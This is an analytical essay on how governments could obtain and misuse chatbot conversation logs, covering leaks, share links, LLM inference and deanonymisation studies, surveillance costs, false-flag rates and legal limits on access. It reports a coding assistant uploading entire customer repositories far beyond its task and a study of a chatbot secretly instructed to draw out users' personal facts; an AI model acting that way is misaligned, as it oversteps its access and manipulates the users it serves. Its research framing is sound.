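In January 2025 DeepSeek left a database of chat records open to anyone on the internet. The following month Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found hidden code on DeepSeek's login page that could send some users' login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. The researchers' finding does not establish that China Mobile received anyone's data.

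Far more conversations became public through share buttons that worked as designed. Many chatbots have a button that creates a web link to a conversation so that users can send it to a friend, but search engines can index the linked page like any other. In 2025, about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google's search results, according to Zaruko's *The AI Privacy Comparison Every Business Needs to See*. More than 370,000 Grok conversations became public in the same way. Meta AI's "Discover" feed showed strangers other users' personal confessions and conversations about illnesses and legal disputes. DeepSeek now warns in its privacy policy that web crawlers may collect shared chats.

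For someone who fears a future government, a public link to a chat may be worse than a private leak. The government could have saved the pages before the provider withdrew the link, so it would not need a court order, a spy or the provider's cooperation.

Criminals can also get chat logs by logging in to users' accounts. Mireshghallah and Li mention more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details that appeared on dark-web markets. Anyone who buys a working password can read the account's whole history, so an account with three years of chats exposes much more than one whose owner clears the history every month.

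In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant, was copying customers' entire code repositories to storage controlled by its maker. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test the assistant uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed. Some repositories may have contained passwords and access keys to other systems, which customers then had to replace.

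The uploads stopped soon after the researcher published his findings, without users installing an update. The company had apparently changed something on its own servers and could presumably have reversed the change just as quietly. Elon Musk, its chief executive, promised that all the data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". Axios noted that it was unclear how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had looked at it, and how customers could verify the deletion.

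## What could a hostile government read out of chat logs, and at what cost?

Cards in the Dutch population register listed a person's religion where any clerk could read it. Chat logs can suggest a user's religion even if the user never states it. A user might ask when the sun sets during Ramadan, whether a brand of sweets contains pork, and how to raise the subject of a headscarf with a new employer. A policeman who read those three questions would guess that the user is Muslim, and a government could use a language model to make the same kind of guess about millions of people.

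The invented examples in the table show how this could work for other facts, and how it could go wrong.

| What a reader might infer | Message that never states it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | A request to shorten a leaflet about a banned strike | The user works for a printer |
| Sexuality | A man asks how to tell his parents about his flatmate | The flatmate has stopped paying rent |
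| Health | A question about whether a drug is safe in early pregnancy | The user is a pharmacist |
| Location | A complaint about the queue at a particular bridge | The user is retelling a friend's story |
| Contacts | A request to translate a note to "Karim at the union" | The user is helping a colleague |

People also state a lot about themselves outright. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 34.5 per cent of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. Their breakdown implies that about 38 in every thousand messages revealed something about the user's location, 13 about physical health, 10 about religion and 5 about political views. Sexual orientation came up in fewer than one in two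 thousand. The volunteers were younger and more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Guessing what people never said

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early test of how well language models can guess personal facts from text. Nine models were given the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, including location, income and sex. When one writer mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, GPT-4 worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. The models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took a 240th of the time.

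"Right" here meant that the model agreed with the researchers, who had read the same comments and could look things up online but did not ask the Reddit users themselves. The researchers had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal such facts.

Zaman and Garimella could check a model's guesses about 1,057 volunteers against what the volunteers said about themselves. They first removed messages that a filter had flagged as describing the sender's age, gender, religion or background. They gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a 2024 model that anyone can download and run. It got the country right for 81 per cent of people, gender for 76 per cent and age bracket for 52 per cent. Answering "male" every time would have been right for 66 per cent, so the model's advantage on gender was modest.

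The model also guessed the religion and voting preference of 212 of the Indian volunteers. Zaman and Garimella report F1 scores of 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting. An F1 score combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of each group's members that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. About 80 per cent of Indians are Hindu, and if the sample had the same mix, a program that answered "Hindu" every time would also have scored 0.71. The religion score is therefore weak evidence that the model could pick out members of a religious minority, which is what a persecutor would usually want.

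The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as Americans. It missed half of the women and almost half of the Pakistanis, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A persecutor using such a model would tend to overlook members of the target group who didn't fit the stereotype and to flag outsiders who did.

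Even one conversation can reveal a lot about a person. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues had Claude play 240 people seeking support from a chatbot. Each had a profile from an American health survey and instructions to treat personal details as private. A separate model could infer between 33 and 41 per cent of each profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5 per cent of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed a sensitive fact about mental health, as would be expected given the subject. The simulated users may have given clearer clues than real ones would, but they disclosed about as much as clients in real counselling transcripts.

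Guesses from chat logs can also cover much more than a register did. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a system that read up to 100 of a volunteer's recent ChatGPT conversations and drew conclusions about their health, personality, routines, family relationships and goals. Users upload photos too, and Mireshghallah and Li warn that models can infer a precise location from one that seems anonymous.

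A government that controlled the provider could make the chatbot draw out personal facts instead of relying on what users happened to reveal. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to steer the conversation towards such facts, and found that 2023 models could already do this.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Opening an account under a false name offers some protection, but language models are weakening it.

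Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised what 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, had written there, and removed names and links. They gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people and got 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. The researchers could check its answers because all 338 users had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages. These users were therefore probably easier to identify than someone hiding from the police.

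The same team also tested the agent on interviews, which are closer to chat logs. An AI had interviewed 125 scientists about their work, and Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts. Of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent apparently identified nine, and it named the wrong person twice. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves, so these numbers are uncertain.

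Newer models can sometimes name a writer without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote them. The model correctly named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. It also gave the correct username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, and for 69 per cent of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. When its stated confidence was 25 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time.

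The model can identify a writer only if it has seen enough of that person's other writing. Another model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, named the writer of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. Shorter texts may also be harder to identify. In a smaller private set, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68 per cent of full reviews but only 31 per cent of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write. Many chatbot prompts are even shorter than those summaries.

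Someone who has published little therefore has reasonable protection from this method. Journalists, academics and prolific activists have much less, and they are often the people a persecutor wants to find. Taking their old articles offline wouldn't help against models already trained on them. A government without access to the leading American models would do worse for now, since the one open model in the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named only about 5 per cent of the conference reviewers.

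### The price of reading everything

Suppose a government obtains the logs of 100 million users, each with 1,000 messages. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces averaging about three-quarters of a word. If the average message is 200 tokens long, the government has 20 trillion tokens to read.

Desai and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-6.1 Sol judge 1,000 documents at $27, at standard prices. The model had to decide whether a human or an AI had written each one and explain why. The documents averaged 751 words, so the $27 covered reading about a million tokens and writing the verdicts. At that rate, reading all the logs would cost about $540 million, or $5.40 per user. A large state could afford that, though it would be a lot for a police force.

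The government could also get through everything for $5.4 million by using a small open model that cost a hundredth as much to run, though the model would make more mistakes. By running a model on its own computers, the government would avoid the risk of an AI company noticing and closing its account. If it had seized the provider's summaries and memories of users, it could start with those.

A government could also read only part of each log. Zaman and Garimella's model guessed gender correctly for 73 per cent of people when it read only the first 5 per cent of each history, almost as many as when it read the whole. Reading 5 per cent of the 20 trillion tokens would cost $27 million at the higher price. Partial reading works for traits that affect everything a person writes, but it would usually miss a single message about an abortion or a same-sex partner.

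Human readers could not have done this. A log of 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, which takes roughly ten hours to read. Reading a hundred million such logs would take a billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 500,000 people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, more relative to the country's population than almost any other secret police in history. Reading the logs would have occupied all of them for more than five years.

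The Stasi also relied on between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, in a country of about 16 million people, to find out what others said in private. Chatbot users write such things down themselves. Unlike a log, informers could ask follow-up questions, befriend a suspect or break up a group from within. But recruiting and running them took years, and citizens could try to work out who they were.

After the first reading, the government could keep a short profile of each user. If it later targeted a different group, it could search the profiles in minutes, provided they contained the relevant facts.

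### A million wrong flags

Reading everyone's logs would produce a huge number of mistakes, even with a good classifier. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the 100 million users belong to a banned movement, and that the classifier catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 95,000 of the 100,000 members and 999,000 people who have nothing to do with the movement, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be right.

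In general, the result depends on how common the group is as well as on how good the classifier is:

*share of flags that are right = (group's share × catch rate) ÷ (group's share × catch rate + everyone else's share × false-alarm rate)*

With a group of 0.1 per cent and a catch rate of 95 per cent, changing the false-alarm rate gives these results.

| False-alarm rate | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
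|---|---|---|
| 8% | About 8 million | 1% |
| 1% | 999,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 90% |

The top row is roughly how often Zaman and Garimella's model mistook men for women. The bottom row is about the best rate that Desai and colleagues measured for models deciding whether English text was AI-written, a question with a much clearer answer than whether somebody supports a movement. Assuming a rate of 1 per cent is therefore probably optimistic. Flags are more often right when the target group is larger. For a minority making up 10 per cent of users, about 91 per cent of the flags would be right at the same 1 per cent rate.

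This offers little comfort, because a persecutor can use the flags as a shortlist. In the original example, a flagged person is 87 times as likely to be a member as a user picked at random. Rereading the 1.1 million flagged logs with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $6 million. The second reading wouldn't remove every error, because GPT-6.1 Sol might make some of the same mistakes as the first model.

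The persecutor could also act only on the matches it was most sure of. Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method for matching Reddit profiles could find at least 9 per cent of the true matches with nine out of ten guesses correct, even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. Identifying 9 per cent of a banned movement's members might expose enough organisers to cripple it.

Governments have acted on weak evidence, as Türkiye did when it wrongly put thousands of phone owners on its list of ByLock users. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites reports that the Chinese authorities sometimes intervene on the basis of uncertain results from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that monitors people for signs of unrest. It also describes SKYNET, an American programme that used the communications metadata of 55 million people to estimate who was linked to terrorism.

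A mistake mostly harms the person flagged, not the regime, particularly if the penalty is easy to impose, such as refusing a passport or taking away a job. But a regime can't ignore errors completely. A million wrongly flagged people would include loyal officials, soldiers and engineers, and the police have only so many officers and cells. These limits would probably make a persecutor choosier about whom it arrests, while it used the rest of the list for milder punishments.

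### Why a chat log is poor evidence

A Dutch registration form in 1941 recorded people's own answers to a direct question about their grandparents. Chatbot messages are much harder to interpret, because people also use chatbots to write stories, rehearse arguments and analyse other people's documents.

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) includes a prompt for profiling users from their messages, with an instruction to ignore quotations, Bible passages, role-play, hypothetical examples and fictional characters. A model can follow that instruction only if it can recognise the fiction. A novelist might mention her thriller on Monday and ask on Thursday how her hero would smuggle a radio past a checkpoint, without saying again that he is invented.

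People also ask on behalf of others, as when a daughter asks about her mother's visa or a teacher asks about a pupil who seems to be gay. When Zaman and Garimella used a model to sort messages by type of personal information, they instructed it that "whatever the user asks about is about them" unless the user clearly said otherwise. That assumption is workable for a study of disclosure, but police who made it could arrest the teacher.

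Families and small offices share accounts to save money. The provider's records may then list every chat under the name of whoever pays the bill, and the text may not show that somebody else was typing.

An investigator could also mistake the model's words for the user's. If a student asks for the best arguments for and against a region's independence, the log will contain several paragraphs of separatist argument, which a keyword search would find under the student's name. Zaman and Garimella avoided this problem by discarding all of ChatGPT's replies before their analysis, and an investigator could do the same but might choose not to.

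A language model can also make a weak case look strong. Zaman and Garimella's model gave reasons for each guess, sometimes citing technical skill as a sign that a person was a man or lived in the West. A similar explanation in a police file of why a user must be a dissident might persuade a busy judge who had not read the chat log.

The context in a full log can also clear people. The novelist's lawyer could point to Monday's message if the court let the defence see the whole log and wanted to know the truth.

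### What phones and payments already reveal

Sceptics have a strong case that a hostile government doesn't need chat logs, because it can already learn enough from other records. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that four time-stamped locations are enough to single out 95 per cent of people in mobile phone data. Phone companies can see who calls whom, and Belarus identified donors through payment records. People also announce their politics on social media. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China whose operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media. Mireshghallah and Li report that AI research tools can find scattered public facts, such as a childhood address or a transgender person's former name, for less than a dollar per task.

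Zaman and Garimella made the most direct comparison. The 212 Indian volunteers also shared their Google and YouTube histories, and the same model made guesses from each source separately. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
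| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

YouTube searches were the best guide to religion, because people looked up prayers and rituals by name. ChatGPT was the best guide to voting preference, but its lead over Google was small and, with only 212 people, could be due to chance. On this evidence, chat logs are about as revealing as search histories for the kinds of facts a register might record.

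The sceptic is therefore mostly right about people who have already done something visible. If someone marched, donated or posted, their phone, bank or social media records could reveal it without any chat logs. The argument is much weaker for people who have not acted on their thoughts. A man who has told only a chatbot that he is gay has left no trace of it in his bank statements, and a woman who considered joining a banned party but decided against it has no membership record.

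Other records can also make chat logs more dangerous by helping a persecutor rule out people who were wrongly flagged. Suppose that, among the 1.1 million people flagged in the earlier example, half of the real members and 2 per cent of those wrongly flagged had carried their phones to a banned protest. Keeping only those people would cut the list to about 67,000, of whom about 70 per cent would be real members.

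## How far do legal limits on government access protect chat logs?

In the United States, where most large providers are based, police generally need a warrant to read someone's stored messages. This requirement comes from a statute and from court decisions about emails and phone location data. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it covers chatbot conversations, but federal investigators have so far acted as if it does.

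### The American rules

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that store electronic messages may give to the government. Investigators can get a user's name, email address or payment details with a subpoena, which a prosecutor can usually issue without a judge's approval. They need a search warrant to get the content of messages. A judge may issue a warrant only on *probable cause*, a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police are looking for. The original Act had a large gap, because investigators needed only a subpoena or a weaker court order once a message was more than 180 days old.

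Congress passed the Act partly because the Constitution seemed to offer little protection. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips. In 1979 it held the same about the phone numbers a person dials. The Court reasoned that people who hand information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on. Under this *third-party doctrine*, police who ask a company for such records are not conducting a search, so they don't need a warrant. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover everything anyone types into a chatbot.

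In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to apply the doctrine to email. Investigators had no warrant when they obtained about 27,000 emails belonging to Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements. The court held that people can reasonably expect the emails they store with a provider to stay private, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government read them without a warrant. The decision binds courts in only four states, but technology companies commonly insist on a warrant for content nationwide.

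The Supreme Court set its own limit on government access in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a robbery suspect's location records. The Court ruled that this was a search, because the records revealed so much and hardly anyone can take part in modern life without a phone.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended that ruling by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police had no suspect, so they got a *geofence warrant*, which ordered Google to report which phones had been within 150 metres of the scene around the time of the robbery. Google found 19 devices and first supplied their movements without names. The officers wanted more data on all 19 and settled for nine only because Google insisted, according to *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*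 (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale. Google then named three people, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had shared it with Google voluntarily. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. She compared the records to a "personal journal", and to emails, documents and photographs that people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. She wrote that phone users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

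The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court, so it is still unclear whether police can write a lawful geofence warrant. The Court also left room for warrantless searches in an emergency.

The rulings mainly protect people the police investigate later. They did little for the men whose records the police had already taken, because courts usually admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officers reasonably believed it was lawful. Courts allowed the evidence against Warshak and Carpenter under this *good-faith exception*, and UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts the same outcome for Chatrie.

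### Do these rules cover prompts?

A chat log resembles a personal journal more than a list of map coordinates does. But in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) warn defence lawyers not to rely on Chatrie alone, because that case concerns location. They would combine it with Warshak, which protects the content that people entrust to a provider.

The third-party doctrine still applies to bank records and dialled numbers, and a court could treat prompts the same way. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in his Chatrie dissent that a person's Google searches still fall squarely within the doctrine. WilmerHale expects courts to protect material more readily if users treat it as their own and if it reveals a lot about them, and both are largely true of chats.

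The Warshak court itself said that a provider's terms could sometimes defeat a customer's expectation of privacy, for instance if the provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" the emails. Chatbot providers scan conversations for rule-breaking and reserve the right to have staff read them, so a prosecutor could argue that their users have a weaker expectation of privacy than Warshak had. Law firm Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, an account of a conference panel held before the Chatrie ruling, adds that a court might also find a weaker expectation of privacy where agents and plug-ins pass the data to several companies.

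Even so, six justices would probably protect chats in some form. Justice Neil Gorsuch rejects the majority's privacy test but voted with the majority because he regarded Chatrie's location history as Chatrie's property and likened it to an electronic diary. If two of the six changed their minds or left the Court, the majority could disappear.

The Stored Communications Act may matter more than the Constitution in everyday cases. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues that the Act already protects prompts as the "contents" of electronic communications, which the Act defines as information about their substance or meaning. She argues that typing to a machine counts as communication because courts have treated a visit to a website as a communication for more than twenty years, although only a computer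 replies. Courts have disagreed more about what counts as content, but they have included search queries and information entered in web forms. On that reasoning, the chatbot's answer is content too.

She also points out that the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI's Grok, and that a federal agent cited the Act when he applied for a warrant to OpenAI, though she concedes that he may simply have copied the wording from an old application. The panel Perkins Coie describes found her reading of the Act reasonable but thought the Act's dated definitions could lead a court to disagree. If one did, the company's policy would matter a great deal. OpenAI gives American police content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, whereas xAI, according to the policy Pfefferkorn quotes, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

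### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

Most known demands for chat logs have named a suspect. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. Such disputes are about whether the police have probable cause and whether they are asking for too much. In a *reverse search*, the police instead start with a prompt and ask the provider to identify everyone who typed it.

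The first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT data, which a court in Maine unsealed in October 2025, had features of both. Agents of Homeland Security Investigations, a unit of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) according to heise online's *Precedent*, were trying to identify the administrator of several websites that hosted images of child sexual abuse. He told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and he shared specific prompts and the answers he received. The warrant ordered OpenAI to find the matching account and disclose its other conversations, linked names and addresses, and any payment data. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the authorities arrested a suspect. In a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Forbes called the warrant the first public example of a "reverse AI prompt request".

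In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) thinks this warrant was properly limited because the agents had good reason to suspect whoever wrote the prompts, and the text was so distinctive that it was very unlikely to match the wrong person. She contrasts it with a demand to identify everyone who searched for a street address, which might catch an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

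Abdalla likewise reports that the request was appropriate but that governments could misuse the technique. The case suggests that OpenAI can search its stored chats for a piece of text and trace it to an account, and it could presumably do the same for ten thousand accounts. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant for prompts about protests, abortion or living in the country without legal status. She also worries that prosecutors will look for a compliant judge, and that gag orders will keep users from finding out in time to object.

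Geofence warrants show how quickly such a method can spread. According to the Chatrie opinion, Google received its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At their peak, geofence warrants made up over a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Google later redesigned its location storage so that it could no longer answer these warrants.

American courts disagree about reverse searches. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. Colorado's supreme court found in 2023 that people have a privacy interest in their search history, and that judges must examine demands for it with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching is a form of free expression. But Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2025 that police did not need a warrant to learn who had searched for a particular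 term. The American law firm Paul, Weiss expects litigation over whether Chatrie changes this. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the right to free speech may prove as important as the right to privacy in defending prompts.

OpenAI's own rules offer some protection. Its policy for government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A demand to identify everyone who asked about abortion pills would seem to fail that test. But OpenAI can change the policy, and it has to obey a valid warrant regardless.

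### How often governments ask

Every six months, OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. Content requests are for conversations, and non-content requests are for details such as names and payment records. The table shows the counts for selected periods.

| Provider and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
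| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the company's latest figures. In two years, content requests increased eighteenfold and non-content requests twenty-one-fold, both faster than the number of ChatGPT users. The totals are still tiny. OpenAI received roughly one content request over the half-year for every six million of the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2026.

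OpenAI complies with most government requests for user data, but not all. In the second half of 2025 it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. In the same period Anthropic disclosed data for both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, and for seven of 20 non-content requests.

These counts give little warning of persecution because they don't break requests down by country or suspected offence, so a demand for a kidnapper's chats looks the same as a demand for a protest organiser's. A reverse search that returned data on 10,000 people would count as one request, so the number of accounts affected is more informative than the number of requests.

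OpenAI and Anthropic report national security demands only as ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, so the true number could have been anywhere from zero to three times the number of content requests it received. Anthropic delays its figures by a year and reported between 0 and 99 for 2024. Some of these demands are national security letters, which let the FBI seek limited information about a user's identity without going to a judge.

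Anthropic also counts *preservation requests*, in which an agency asks a provider to keep an account's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order. Anthropic received seven, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. OpenAI accepts such requests but doesn't include them in its table. It handles demands from civil lawsuits through a separate process, and they are not in these figures either (OpenAI, 2026).

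The companies also send the authorities many reports without waiting for a request. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic made 15,079. American law requires companies to report such material once they know of it. Few people would want this reporting to stop, but it shows that a provider can already scan for a category of banned content and report users on a large scale.

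### Europe and China

European users of ChatGPT contract with OpenAI's Irish company. The company requires an order authorised by an Irish judge before giving data to the Irish authorities, except in emergencies. Other governments normally have to request data through official channels between states, though the company may sometimes answer a foreign order directly.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but lets member states restrict people's rights for policing and national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union has been stricter about access to phone and internet records. It ruled in 2021 that a court or an independent body must approve police access in advance, and that a prosecutor directing the investigation is not independent enough.

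An EU regulation on electronic evidence, which took effect in August 2026, makes it easier for police to get data across borders. With a judge's approval, investigators in one member state can order a provider in another to hand over content within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, which probably includes chatbots with a saved history. The authorities in the provider's country usually receive a copy of a demand for content and can object if it would clearly violate a fundamental right. They don't receive one if the suspect lives, and allegedly committed the offence, in the country making the demand. If a member state turned on its own dissidents, they would therefore lose this protection.

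China has far weaker limits. Its police approve their own searches, without a judge. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and security agencies. Chatbot providers must also verify their users' real identities. China's personal information law applies to government bodies, and another law requires agencies to follow strict approval procedures when they demand data. But the approval comes from within the state, and a company that objected could not challenge the demand in an independent court.

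DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, so these laws also apply to its foreign users. The risk this poses depends on which government a person fears. An exile from China would be reckless to confide in DeepSeek, but an American worried about a future American government might be safer with a Chinese provider than with OpenAI. An American warrant has no force in China, and Chinese law forbids companies from giving stored data to foreign police without official permission.

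### An AI privilege, and other proposals

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an "AI privilege" that would make conversations with a chatbot confidential, like those with a lawyer or doctor. American courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapy because patients won't speak frankly if a court can later force the therapist to repeat what they said. People use chatbots for the same kind of conversation, so this reasoning gives some support to Altman's proposal.

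Courts have so far not accepted a privilege for AI chats. In a securities-fraud case, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. Prosecutors had argued that a chatbot is not a lawyer and that its users have no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The judge let the warrant stand but left the defendant free to claim privilege for particular items later. A broad privilege would also hide evidence of serious crimes, and it could help OpenAI resist demands for chats in lawsuits against the company.

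A privilege for AI chats would be a useful but narrow safeguard against persecution. It would mainly keep chats out of legal proceedings, and an intelligence agency deciding whom to follow would not need to use them in court. Lawyer-client privilege also has an exception for clients who seek help with a crime. If an AI privilege had the same exception, it would protect fewer chats every time a legislature created a new offence.

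Some groups have proposed restricting what providers may do with the logs. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes the People-First Chatbot Bill, model legislation that the Consumer Federation of America published with the support of dozens of other groups. He says it raises questions about, among other things, the sale and sharing of chat logs, including government access to them. He warns that a law covering only a chatbot's inputs and outputs could miss the memories and hidden intermediate text that a provider may also store. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, New Jersey has advanced a bill based on the model, with strong privacy safeguards and a right to sue companies.

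A state law of this kind could stop a provider from voluntarily handing over its logs and could bind the state's own police, but it could not block a valid federal warrant.

### Alabama and the NAACP's members

*NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) is the best American example of a court protecting a list of names from a hostile government. In 1956 Alabama sued to drive the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organisation for Black Americans, out of the state. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members. The NAACP produced most of the other records the court wanted but withheld the names of ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000.

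The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the fine, and Alabama never got the list. The NAACP had shown that members whose names became public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. The Court held that forcing the NAACP to name the rest would interfere with their freedom of association.

The NAACP had advantages that a chatbot user lacks. It held its membership list itself and was willing to be punished for keeping it secret, whereas a user depends on a company with shareholders and other business before the same government. The hostile government was a state, so an independent federal court could overrule it. Even so, Alabama kept the NAACP from operating there until 1964, and the case went to the Supreme Court four times.

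The Court had ruled differently in 1928, when it let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership list. In 1958 it explained the difference by pointing to the Klan's violence. The distinction seems sensible, but it gives a government that wants a list a reason to call the group violent. Türkiye and Belarus described the organisations they pursued as terrorist or extremist. The European Court of Human Rights' rulings against Türkiye came years after the convictions.

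### Ways around the law

A government can suspend a legal protection in an emergency. Germany's 1919 constitution guaranteed the secrecy of letters, telegrams and phone calls. President Hindenburg suspended that guarantee by decree on 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the parliament building. He acted at Hitler's request and used an emergency power in the same constitution. The decree stayed in force until 1945. In the United States, the Second War Powers Act similarly opened census records that had been confidential by law.

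A legislature can open chat logs to searches without suspending any legal protections, because a warrant requires evidence of a crime and the legislature decides what counts as a crime. If it bans a political party or a medical treatment, a judge who applies the same warrant rules as before will sign warrants for chats about it.

The US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were lawful at the time, which should protect the writers of old chats from prosecution for those acts, but it doesn't protect them from every penalty. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Supreme Court allowed the government to deport three long-settled immigrants for having belonged to the Communist Party. All three had left or been dropped by the party before a 1940 law made past membership a ground for deportation. The Court held that the ban on retroactive punishment did not apply because deportation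 is not a criminal penalty. By the same reasoning, a government might use a ten-year-old chat to expel an immigrant.

Foreigners abroad have less protection, and most ChatGPT users live outside the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican man's homes in Mexico, and courts generally don't extend it to foreigners abroad who have no significant ties to the United States. The Stored Communications Act may still protect them when an American company holds their messages. But in 2008 Congress let intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. A foreign government can also seek chat logs from OpenAI, which says it may comply with an order that is valid under that government's own law and consistent with American law and international human rights norms.

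A persecutor can also get much of what they need without a warrant. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* reports on the Justice Department's use of grand jury powers to identify people who criticise immigration enforcement online. In such cases the criticism is already public, so investigators need only the name. Chat logs are private, but once a shared link or a leak exposes a conversation, a subpoena for the account details could be enough to identify its author.

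Governments can also pressure companies outside court. In June 2026 Anthropic turned off its two most advanced models worldwide after the US government raised national security concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026). That dispute was not about user data, but a government that can get a company's best products withdrawn has strong leverage when it asks for anything else.

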